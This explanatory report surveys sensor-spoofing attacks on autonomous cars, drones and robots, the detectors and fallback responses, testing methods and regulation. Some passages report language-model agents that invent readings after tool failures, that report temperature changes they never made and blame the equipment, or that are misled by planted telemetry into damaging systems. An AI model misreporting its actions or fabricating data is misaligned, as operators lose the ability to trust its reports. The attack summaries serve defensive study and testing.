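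The path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. These distances combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so the car wouldn't be 21.8 metres off course at any one moment. Dividing by √64 gives a typical gap per point of about half a metre when the explanation stayed the same and 2.7 metres, most of a lane's width, when it changed.

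Treating a changed explanation as an alarm caught 64.7% of the large deviations, with a false alarm rate of 10.2%. This worked best under the mildest noise (78.7% caught, 4.1% false alarms) and worst under the heaviest (63.3% and 27.1%). The model's wording was just as confident with corrupted images as with clean ones, so monitoring for hesitant wording wouldn't help.

A car on the road couldn't use this alarm as tested, because the alarm needs the undisturbed image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but they haven't tried this yet. The disturbances tested were also natural, whereas an attacker might change the path without changing the explanation.

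In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) check whether the path matches the explanation, which doesn't require a clean image. They examined 150 pairs of explanations and paths from a later version of the model, Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something that wasn't in the scene or that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the other 74 (3%). An automatic monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms.

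This check is better suited to catching errors in a model's reasoning than to catching false input. If a replayed video shows an empty road, the model can explain that the road is clear and plan to drive on, and its explanation will match its plan. Robots that use a learned world model to predict the result of an action before taking it have the same problem. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a corrupted prediction can make a dangerous action appear safe.

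### Agents that read sensors through tools

A software agent might manage a food company's cold store. It reads the thermometers, a door camera and the compressor's log through tools, and it can change the temperature setting, call a technician or order staff to throw stock away. If someone makes a thermometer report 12°C when the room is at 4°C, the agent may order staff to throw away good food even though it is following its owner's instructions.

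*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) demonstrates one way to feed false readings to such a system. The researchers used credentials taken from devices that follow Matter, a smart-home standard, to build copies of a commercial smart plug and three sample devices. The copies sent falsified data to the home controller and intercepted its commands. When the original was also switched on, the controller seemed to choose between the two at random, which a defender might notice. A further attack on the network made the controller choose the copy. Signing messages doesn't prevent this attack, because the copy holds the original's keys.

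A filter against prompt injection doesn't help either, because it scans for hidden instructions and a reading such as "12°C" contains none. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the integrity of instructions from the integrity of facts. Of their 58 attack records, 29 concern perception, but only four concern the stored facts about objects, positions and feedback that an agent uses to plan.

There is little evidence on whether agents question implausible readings, and little of it involves falsified physical sensors. The nearest example comes from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act. In one task, a GPS record placed a person on foot at two points about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, a speed of 42 km/h. About ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, trusted a tool's verdict and did not notice that the movement was impossible.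 *AgentAbstain* uses this case to illustrate a type of failure, so the case doesn't show how often models make this error, and newer models may do better.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by general agents. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Giving an agent a contradictory reading therefore doesn't guarantee that it will correct its mistake. Because the study looked only at failures, it doesn't measure how often agents catch a contradiction and recover.

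An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate sensor readings. In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a language-model agent controlled real climate equipment. During one run, it issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes to the temperature setting. Twice it saw that the setting hadn't changed, and both times it blamed the equipment.

Missing readings cause a related problem. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Whether the tool's reply clearly signalled the failure mattered most. Jamming a thermometer can therefore lead an agent that depends on it to invent a reading.

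The clearest evidence of deliberate attacks comes from computer operations. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which specially written requests to a service planted misleading entries in its telemetry, the measurements and logs a system produces about itself. Agents responsible for fixing faults read the entries and damaged the systems they were supposed to protect. A filter based on the telemetry's known structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal work. The filter may be less effective against a false temperature reading, because it has the same structure as a true one.

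*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that common benchmarks leave out missing, delayed or inconsistent tool replies and assume that every reply is clean and accurate. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent would notice a spoofed sensor.

### Checks outside the language model

An agent may overlook a contradiction or explain it away, so ordinary software should do the most important checks, both before the agent sees a reading and before anything carries out its commands.

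**Provenance labels** tell the agent where a reading came from. For the cold store, a label could give the thermometer's identity, the time of measurement, whether the signature was valid, and a status such as "current", "late" or "missing". The software that fetches the reading has to write the label, because an attacker could otherwise put a false one in the data. Explicit status labels have some experimental support. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that one extra sentence giving agents a named way to report a failure cut dishonest answers to about a tenth, but this result concerns missing values. Labels would not expose a copied device with valid keys, because its readings would be labelled as genuine.

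**Range checks** reject readings that are impossible or that change impossibly fast. Suppose the cold store can't warm by more than 0.2°C per minute with its door closed. A jump from 4°C to 12°C in one minute then fails the check, even though both temperatures are possible. An attacker who raises the false reading by 0.1°C per minute passes the check, and the reading reaches 12°C after 80 minutes.

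Limits on commands help, but they don't detect false readings. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents controlled two small heaters. One agent checked that the power stayed between 0 and 0.3 watts, and another judged whether the command would bring the temperature closer to its target. If a thermometer reads too low, a command to keep heating passes both checks.

A limit on the total change is harder to get around, because it applies whether the sensor or the agent is wrong. The climate equipment in *Narrow and Deep* had such a limit, enforced by a safety layer that every setting change had to pass through. In one run, the agent reached the limit and kept requesting more change. The layer rejected five requests in a row, and the run ended. Those runs involved mistakes by the agent, not an attack on the sensors.

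**A second source** is the best protection against false readings that drift slowly and stay plausible. It matters most before an irreversible action. An agent can lower the temperature setting by one degree without confirmation because it can raise it again, but it needs confirmation before throwing away the stock. The second source could be the compressor's power consumption, a thermometer of another make on a separate network, or a member of staff with a handheld thermometer. Two tools that read the same database count as one source, even if their replies look different.

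The software that carries out the command has to enforce this rule. An instruction in the agent's prompt to "verify first" leaves the decision to the model, which may query the same thermometer twice and accept the second reading as confirmation.

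## Deciding what the machine does after an alarm

Every check described so far sometimes raises a false alarm, and larger fleets have more of them. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks. One vehicle then has a false alarm about once in 28 hours of driving, which its operator might accept. But 3,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day run the check 1.08 billion times a day. If every alarm led to an immediate stop, the fleet would make about 1,080 unnecessary stops a day.

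### Waiting for more alarms

The simplest way to avoid responding to false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If a detector gives a false alarm in 1% of checks and the errors are independent, three in a row will occur only about once in a million checks. In practice errors cluster, because a gust of wind or a reflection from a building outlasts a single check. If half of all false alarms are followed by another at the next check, about one check in 400 will be the third false alarm in a row. At ten checks per second, the machine would then respond to a false alarm every 40 seconds on average, instead of every 28 hours.

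The machine also keeps moving while it waits for more alarms. The table shows how far it travels between the first alarm and the last one it needs, at ten checks per second.

| Alarms needed in a row | Added delay | Delivery robot at 1.5 m/s | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 m | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 m | 2.8 m |
| 10 | 0.9 seconds | 1.4 m | 12.5 m |

A long run of alarms is also easy to interrupt, because one missed detection ends it. If a detector catches an attack in 90% of checks, ten checks will produce ten alarms only 35% of the time. A rule that requires at least eight alarms out of ten would trigger 93% of the time.

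Wind can push a drone about and make correct sensor readings look wrong. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting false alarms in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. They compared four ways of finding a false sensor, each on 20 simulated flights without an attack. Three methods used only the latest error, and each wrongly blamed a sensor on three or four flights. The fourth, part of a system called DeLorean, used errors over four steps and wrongly blamed a sensor on one flight. Needless recoveries lengthened missions by more than 10% with the simpler methods and by about 1% with DeLorean. Twenty flights are too few to estimate the false-alarm rates precisely, but the saving in time is large.

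*TRACER* (2026), a recovery system for adaptive cruise control, started its recovery in all 60 attack episodes, ten for each of six attacks. That result doesn't show how often it starts recovery needlessly on ordinary journeys.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What it needs | How long it stays safe | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one reading | A recent estimate that the machine can trust | A few readings | A slow drift never triggers it |
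| Drop one sensor | A correct diagnosis and another source of the same information | Possibly the rest of the trip | A wrong diagnosis discards an honest sensor and keeps the false one |
| Continue on a prediction | A trusted starting point and a good model of the machine's motion | Seconds for a car, longer for a slow robot | The error grows with every metre |
| Slow down | Working brakes and a trusted speed reading | Minutes, if nearby traffic is slow too | Faster traffic may hit the machine from behind, and a fixed-wing aircraft may stall |
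| Hand over to a person | Someone who is ready, a working link and independent information | As long as the person can see what is happening | The machine has to stay safe until the person takes over |
| Stop | A suitable place | Depends on the place | The machine may block a road, and attackers can trigger the stop |

The advantage of dropping a suspect sensor is that the machine can carry on with its task. A car under GPS attack, for example, can rely more on its camera and a detailed map. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested such a switch in a simulator and on a public dataset in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*. In a drone swarm, a few drones with a trusted position can correct the others' position estimates. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* simulated a false position that drifted by up to one centimetre per second. After 400 seconds, the drones'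 uncorrected estimates were off by up to 3.6 metres and the corrected ones by about half a metre.

Prediction alone works for much less time. If a car's heading estimate is off by one degree, the car drifts sideways by 1.7 centimetres for every metre it drives. At 50 km/h, it drifts the 29 centimetres to the lane line in 1.2 seconds. A delivery robot with the same error, travelling at 1.5 metres per second with a metre to spare on each side of a corridor, takes 38 seconds to reach the wall.

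Slowing down lengthens these times and shortens the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only five from 30 km/h. Slowing down is usually the best response to weak evidence, because a false alarm then delays the machine by only a few seconds.

Sometimes the machine can't tell which sensors are false but can still find an action that is safe either way. In the earlier example, two of a robot's sensors placed it at the loading bay and two at the main entrance. If driving forward is dangerous at one and turning is dangerous at the other, the robot may still be able to reverse slowly. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives a method for finding such actions in machines described by linear equations. The method keeps every state that could explain the readings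 and computes a command that is safe in all of them.

A handover also needs a plan for when nobody answers or the link fails. The usual fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), one ISO technical report assigns this manoeuvre to the automated driving system, while another source uses a separate system. After a sensor attack, a separate system helps only if it doesn't depend on the same false readings.

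Even a stopped machine can cause trouble. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of the company's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Waymo paused its service there in November after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither case involved an attacker. A drone in flight has to land or hover. Landing may put it on a road or let the attacker capture it, and hovering drains the battery and requires reliable position data.

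### A car that loses its trusted position

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when an alarm shows that its satellite position is moving sideways, as in the attack on Apollo's localisation. The car can reject that position at once, but its combined estimate may already contain part of the error. If it brakes gently, at two metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres to stop. With a heading error of one degree and steering only by prediction, it stops 84 centimetres to one side, across the lane line. Braking three times as hard stops it in 16 metres and limits the drift to 28 centimetres, just inside the lane, but a car following closely may run into it.

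The car therefore needs another way to stay in its lane while it brakes, and the lane lines can provide one. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defence called LD3 that works as follows:

1. A camera measures where the car is between the lane lines, and LD3 compares this with the position from the localisation program.
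2. If the two disagree too much, the car stops in its current lane. A longer drive to a better place would give the attacker more time.
3. While it brakes, the car steers by a combination of both sources. LD3 gives less weight to whichever source is pushing the car more aggressively to one side, in case the attacker has fooled the lane detection instead.

On recorded drives, LD3 detected every attack before the car touched a lane line, raised no false alarms and always stopped the car within its lane. In a test on a real, car-sized vehicle, LD3 stopped the vehicle in the middle of the lane. Without LD3, the vehicle left the lane and the researchers had to stop it by hand. Attackers who knew the defence and tried to stay below its threshold couldn't push the car far enough to achieve their goals.

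Shen and colleagues also adapted SAVIOR, the check based on vehicle dynamics, and found that it performed close to random guessing for this purpose. An error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane, and the dynamics equations aren't accurate enough to detect an error that small at high speed or on bends.

LD3 needs visible lane lines, which many junctions lack. This limitation mattered little against the attack on Apollo, because the attacker can't choose where the localisation program becomes uncertain. Of 1,813 starting points, only 15 led to a successful attack on a stretch without lines. The researchers didn't consider an attacker who falsifies the position and the lane detection together. LD3 raised no false alarms on a limited set of drives, but that is weak evidence for a fleet that makes a billion checks a day. Stopping in the lane is also far more dangerous on a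 motorway than on a quiet street.

### Finding the false sensor and rebuilding the state

Stopping in place is harder for a drone, so much of the work on drones tries to replace the false readings and keep flying. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) describe a drone that descends because its satellite altitude reading is falsely high. Their method detects that the reported altitude doesn't fit the drone's commands, calculates the altitude from a physical model and brings the drone back to a safe height. The drone came closer to the middle of the target range when the method ignored only the false sensor than when it ignored all the sensors.

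DeLorean finds the false sensors automatically:

1. In normal operation, it saves the machine's recent position, speed, tilt and other quantities.
2. After an alarm, it looks for quantities that repeatedly change by more than they normally do, and blames the sensors that measure them.
3. It calculates what those sensors should now report, starting from the last trusted state and applying the machine's equations of motion.
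4. It combines these values with live readings from the remaining sensors and passes the result to a recovery controller.

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues compared DeLorean with older methods on simulated drones and rovers. Among the older methods, PID-Piper corrects commands with a learned model, and LQR-O treats every sensor as compromised after any alarm. The table shows the share of missions that succeeded, by how many of the five sensor types were under attack.

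| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

DeLorean has no advantage over LQR-O when all five sensor types are giving false readings, because no correct readings remain. With one false type, recovery lengthened the mission by 2.4% with DeLorean and 14.5% with LQR-O. In tests on three real drones and a real rover, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three sensor types under attack and 80% to 90% of missions with four or five. None of the vehicles crashed. In one takeoff with false satellite and accelerometer readings, LQR-O made a drone climb to 18 metres instead of 10, while DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path in a similar flight.

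These tests were easier than a real attack. The researchers added errors to the readings in software instead of sending false signals, and put no obstacles in the way. They counted a mission as successful if the machine ended within ten metres of its destination, which is too far for a delivery to a door. Slow attacks on the satellite position went undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean has to save data from at least that far back. In one test, a slowly growing error got into the saved data and put the drone 3.3 metres off course, although it recovered.

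Obstacles make recovery much harder. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) retested the older methods with obstacles, restricted zones and altitude limits. DeLorean recovered the machine in only about 46% of these missions, and 81% of its failures ended in a collision. This is consistent with the earlier result, because DeLorean's designers had left obstacle avoidance to a separate system.

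SpecGuard, a controller trained by trial and error to respect such limits under attack, recovered the machine in 92% of missions and caused no collisions. Against slow attacks it succeeded in 90% of missions, compared with 43% for DeLorean. It still broke at least one limit in 13.5% of missions when one sensor gave false readings, and in 24% when the satellite position and gyroscope readings were both false. In tests on real machines, it recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, which is encouraging but a small sample.

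A newer approach needs no alarm. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a drone's controller to work with false readings at all times, so a false alarm can't switch it into the wrong mode. In the first stage of training, the controller received the details of each attack; afterwards, it had to infer them from recent readings. In simulation, it completed an average of 88% of missions across attacks on five sensors, and 80.7% under slow satellite attacks, with no crashes. A version trained only on satellite attacks completed 60% of missions with false gyroscope readings and 50% when the accelerometer readings were false too. Performance fell when the attack was new, so buyers should ask which attacks the training included.

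Any fallback also has to end. If a machine trusts a sensor again as soon as the alarm stops, an attacker can keep it switching between modes by turning the false signal on and off. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) dealt with a similar problem, without an attacker, in a robot that sometimes lost the line it was following. After finding the line again, the robot paused for 0.6 seconds and then applied looser limits for 0.8 seconds, which nearly always prevented an immediate relapse.

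That robot found its line again in 86.6% of 119 cases, taking a median of 3.26 seconds. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring both the success rate and the time taken. In some of the failures, the robot's position error led it farther from the line, so moving based on a poor position estimate can be worse than waiting. After an attack, a machine should wait longer than this robot did and compare the suspect sensor's readings with those from other sensors before trusting it again.

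### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

If a machine stops at every alarm, anyone who can trigger an alarm can stop it. This is the main objection to cautious responses. A better detector doesn't solve the problem, because a crude attack that would never have fooled the machine is enough to set off the alarm.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* demonstrates two opposite attacks on a deployed vehicle. False LiDAR points in the shape of a person made it swerve and eventually abandon its mission, while removing real points made it drive into an obstacle. Making the vehicle more cautious to prevent such collisions can make it more vulnerable to false points.

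An attacker can use real, harmless objects to stop a self-driving car without falsifying any sensor data. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware for situations in which such objects make a car give up. They found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In one, Apollo adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 metres remains. If someone puts cardboard boxes just outside both sides of a lane 2.8 metres wide, the margins leave 2.0 metres and the car stops, although it would fit with about 35 centimetres to spare on each side. False boxes in the LiDAR data would have the same effect.

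Such a stop can be dangerous as well as annoying, for instance on a motorway exit or in front of a fire station. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a company might cause such stops to harm a rival's robotaxi service. The following measures limit the damage.

**Stopping places** keep a halted machine out of the way. An operator can mark lay-bys or wide pavements along a route, but a car that has lost its position may be unable to reach them and have to stop at whatever kerb or lane it can still detect. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that recovery also fails if nobody has loaded a safe place in advance, or if that place is temporarily unsafe. They propose that a large AI model choose a landing place from a drone's camera image, such as an empty roof rather than a crowded one, while a separate program checks that the drone can reach it safely. They haven't evaluated the idea yet, and the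 camera it depends on may also be under attack.

**Limited fallback driving** lets a machine leave the area the attacker can reach. A delivery robot with a suspect satellite position could follow a wall for 50 metres at walking pace, as long as it has a reliable obstacle sensor. The distance limit matters because without it an attacker could use the fallback to lead the robot away.

**Remote help** can resolve many false alarms, but at three minutes each, the 1,080 in the opening example would take 54 hours of operator time a day, or about seven shifts. An attacker who set off alarms in 200 vehicles at once would create ten hours of work, and with ten operators the last vehicle would wait about an hour. The whole fleet would normally have only about two false alarms a minute, though, so 30 in one district within a minute suggest a common cause, such as a storm or an attack.

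Remote operators can also make things worse. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a team finally had to drive out to it.

The operator may be watching the same falsified feed as the machine. If a replayed recording shows an empty corridor, the operator will probably dismiss the alarm and tell the robot to drive on. Stuxnet put the operators at Natanz in this position by playing back normal readings.

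A remote operator needs at least one independent source to check the robot's video against, such as the building's own camera or a person on site. The screen should show which sensor raised the alarm, and the operator can request a random camera movement to test whether the picture is live. Without such evidence, the software should allow only commands that are safe even if the picture is false. The operator could then keep the robot waiting, or let it creep forward as long as a bumper or another trusted sensor can still stop it.

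## Testing a system and judging the evidence

A detector and the response to its alarm have to work together, so a defender should test the complete machine as well as its parts. It makes sense to test first on recorded data, which is cheap and safe, and then use the results to choose which cases are worth the cost and risk of aiming real signals at a moving machine.

### Four stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
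|---|---|---|
| Replay altered logs | Whether the software accepts false data, and how often it raises false alarms on normal data | What the machine would do next, or whether an attacker could produce the data |
| Simulate the closed loop | Whether an error ends in a crash or a failed task, even at dangerous speeds | How the real sensors, processor and brakes behave |
| Inject faults on real hardware | Whether the alarm and the response come in time on the actual machine | Whether a physical signal could cause the fault |
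| Run trials on a closed site | Whether a real attack works on the product in the conditions tested | Rare failures, other conditions and better-equipped attackers |

**Altered logs** are recordings of normal operation into which the tester has inserted an attack. For the delivery robot, a tester could take a month of recorded deliveries, add a slow drift to the satellite position in some of them, and run the robot's software on all of them. The unaltered recordings are just as important because they give the false alarm rate. The weakness of this method is that the recorded data doesn't change in response to the software. If the software brakes for a false obstacle, the next recorded scan still comes from a robot moving at full speed, so the test measures only the first reaction.

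**Closed-loop simulation** removes that weakness because each action changes what the simulated sensors report next. The result depends on how accurately the attack is simulated, so the tester should measure the attack's effect on a real sensor and reproduce the size, noise and gaps of that effect in the simulator. The robot-arm trials showed that a guess can be badly wrong.

Readers of research papers need to check which stage of testing a result comes from. Li and colleagues use "physical" to describe the kind of attack, and they apply it to several camera attacks whose only listed test setting is CARLA, a driving simulator, or Unreal Engine, a game engine. Khan and colleagues name limited real-world testing and short evaluations as gaps in the research on self-driving cars.

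**Fault injection** puts false readings into the real machine, for instance through a sensor's driver or cable, while it drives in an empty hall. This can reveal an alarm that comes late because the processor is busy, or a fallback that nobody has configured. The result depends on where the tester inserts the reading. A false message inserted after the authentication check doesn't test that check. False LiDAR points inserted in software bypass the sensor's random pulse timing, which makes the attack look easier than it is.

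**Closed-site trials** use real light, sound or radio waves. Testers need permission from the owners of the site and the machine, and usually from the radio regulator if they transmit radio signals. Counterfeit satellite signals are a particular problem because they can mislead aircraft and phones outside the site. Feeding the signal through a cable avoids this but bypasses the antenna, so it can't test a defence that depends on the signal's direction. Testers can try such a defence in a shielded room, which also contains the signal.

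Testers should keep lasers within eye-safe limits and use a dummy in place of any pedestrian. Someone must also be able to stop the machine without relying on the sensors under attack.

All four stages need runs without an attack in the same conditions, because a system can fail without being attacked. In the LiDAR tests at 60 km/h, one detector missed the pedestrian at close range about half the time with no attacker present. Repeating some of the simulated cases on the site also helps, because if the simulator gets those wrong, its other results deserve little trust.

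### What to measure

A useful test report gives five results:

- **Outcome.** How often did the machine finish its task, hit something or leave its lane, with and without the defence? A drop in detection accuracy matters only if it changes one of these.
- **Detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.** This is the share of attacks that set off the alarm. Any detector can reach 100% by raising the alarm constantly, so the figure means nothing alone. False alarms per hour are easier to judge than a percentage of checks.
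- **Time to detection**, counted from the first false reading. The report should include attacks that the detector missed. If it caught nine attacks after one second and never noticed the tenth, an average of one second hides the most important run.
- **Performance without an attack.** The defence may slow the machine, make it less precise or cause needless stops.
- **Result against an adaptive attacker.** The testers should know how the defence works, including its thresholds, and try to get past it. The report should state how many attempts they had, and how far off course they pushed the machine before the alarm.

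The thresholds have to stay fixed during the final test. A supplier who adjusts them on the test data will get a better score than the product will achieve in use.

The false alarm rate also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a fleet drives 30,000 hours a day, has one false alarm per 1,000 hours and suffers one real attack a month. It will have about 900 false alarms in 30 days. Even if the detector catches the attack, only about one alarm in 900 will be real, and staff who have dismissed the others may well dismiss that one too.

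### How much a few trials can prove

Real-world trials are expensive, so there are usually few of them. If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. An attack that works one time in four would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests, so ten failures are weak evidence of safety.

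| Trials, with no successful attack | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 30 trials or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. By the same reasoning, an attack that succeeds ten times out of ten has a true success rate of at least 74%, which is enough to show that a machine is vulnerable. A few trials can therefore establish a weakness much more easily than they can rule one out.

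The calculation is slightly longer for a test with both successes and failures, but the uncertainty is just as large. The SpecGuard controller described earlier recovered a real drone in 18 of 20 missions. Its observed failure rate was 10%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred camera frames from a single drive share the same light, road and aim, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial. A tester who wants 300 independent trials has to set up the attack 300 times, and should vary the test conditions to cover those the machine will meet in service.

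The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A detector that runs for 300 hours without a false alarm could still have a true rate of one per 100 hours. At that rate, the fleet above would have 300 false alarms a day.

Choosing the best result afterwards makes small samples even less reliable. Suppose a supplier tries 20 settings of a detector on ten attacks, and each setting really catches 80% of attacks. Each setting has an 11% chance of catching all ten, so on average about two of the 20 will have a perfect score. The supplier can truthfully advertise one of those scores, and only a new test would reveal that the setting is no better than the rest.

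### Altered traffic signs on commercial cars

The best public example of the gap between attack results in the laboratory and on commercial products is a study that tested published attacks on cars that people can buy, which researchers rarely do. The attacks used altered traffic signs rather than spoofed sensors, so the study doesn't provide success rates for lasers or false satellite signals.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system. In the study of commercial sign recognition mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues asked whether such attacks work across products. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

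Researchers rebuilt three attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign, designing a separate version of each attack with each of two publicly available detectors. They then drove four recent car models past the altered stop and speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type. The table compares the results with the success rates the original papers reported against detectors the attacker hadn't seen.

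| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The laboratory scores didn't even predict which attack would work best. FTE had the highest score, and its inventors had used it to fool an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four car models tested. RP2 had the lowest score but hid a stop sign from one of the cars in every run.

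Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, and neither hid a speed limit sign from it. The low overall success rate therefore does not show that this car is safe from such attacks.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times. By the calculation above, an attack that failed all three times could have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that worked all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. They argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because the car had many chances to detect the sign in each run and the outcome never varied. This is reasonable, but those chances weren't independent.

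More runs would also have meant testing in changing daylight, and light strongly affects how well the patches work. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and thirty runs would have taken at least ten. Outdoor testers often have to choose between running many trials and keeping conditions constant.

Part of the gap may come from the way the original papers measured success. They averaged it over camera frames, which ignores the memory for signs described earlier. If the car has *m* separate chances to memorise a sign, and the attack works with probability *x* each time, then

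chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ

chance of adding a false sign = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five independent frames, it hides a real sign in all five about 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one about 97% of the time. The average success rate per frame would be 50% in both cases.

In tests against the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the sign in an average of 56.8% of frames over the last 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres away. After allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues estimate its success rate at 6.6%. SIB hid signs in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate at which it created false ones. With memory included, SIB was more successful at creating false signs (87.6%) than at hiding real ones (45.1%).

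Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory for a full minute after seeing it for one second, and the one car that the attacks fooled was among these three. The fourth no longer had the sign in memory when the researchers first checked, after 20 seconds, yet it resisted all six attacks. Other differences between the products must matter too, and nobody outside the manufacturers can inspect them.

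For safety, the researchers used the roof of an empty parking structure, kept the patches out of sight of public roads and drove at five miles per hour. They also told all the manufacturers about the results. The low speed probably made the signs harder to hide, because the cars had about five times as long to recognise each one as they would on the road. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at five miles per hour, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour.

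### What rules and standards require

As of December 2026, the main rules for cars and robots require manufacturers to assess and test security, but none sets a level of spoofing that a machine must withstand.

**Road vehicles** come under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne. Before approval, a manufacturer must assess the risks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures implemented". The vehicle must also have measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks" and to record data for later analysis. The approval authority then tests a sample of the measures, alone or with the manufacturer,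 concentrating on the highest risks.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. Several concern sensors, but the listed countermeasures fit them poorly:

| Threat in the annex | Listed countermeasure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| False messages, including satellite navigation messages | "verify the authenticity and integrity of messages" | A prompt rebroadcast of a genuine signal can pass |
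| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Doesn't stop a laser or a loudspeaker |
| Manipulating what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Measures against unauthorised access | Doesn't help if the attacker never touches the vehicle |

The annex also includes replay attacks, but its example is installing an old version of the software, not playing back old sensor data. For falsified driving data such as speed, it suggests comparing different sources. It doesn't mention LiDAR, radar or cameras by name.

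If a listed countermeasure isn't enough, the manufacturer must find another that is. The regulation leaves the minimum performance levels to each approval authority, which has to share them with the others. Approval therefore shows that a manufacturer assessed the risks and that an authority checked some of the defences, but not how far a false satellite signal can push the car off course.

The text of UN R155 is still changing. A supplement adopted in 2023 was meant to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so a buyer can't ask for a LiDAR approved under the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British concept from April 2026 that would add approvals for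 separate components.

**ISO/SAE 21434** is the engineering standard that many carmakers use to meet the regulation. It describes how to manage security risks from design to disposal, including how to analyse threats and check that the defences meet their goals. But it doesn't prescribe particular technologies, and the manufacturer chooses the goals, so two companies can follow the standard and sell cars with very different resistance to spoofing.

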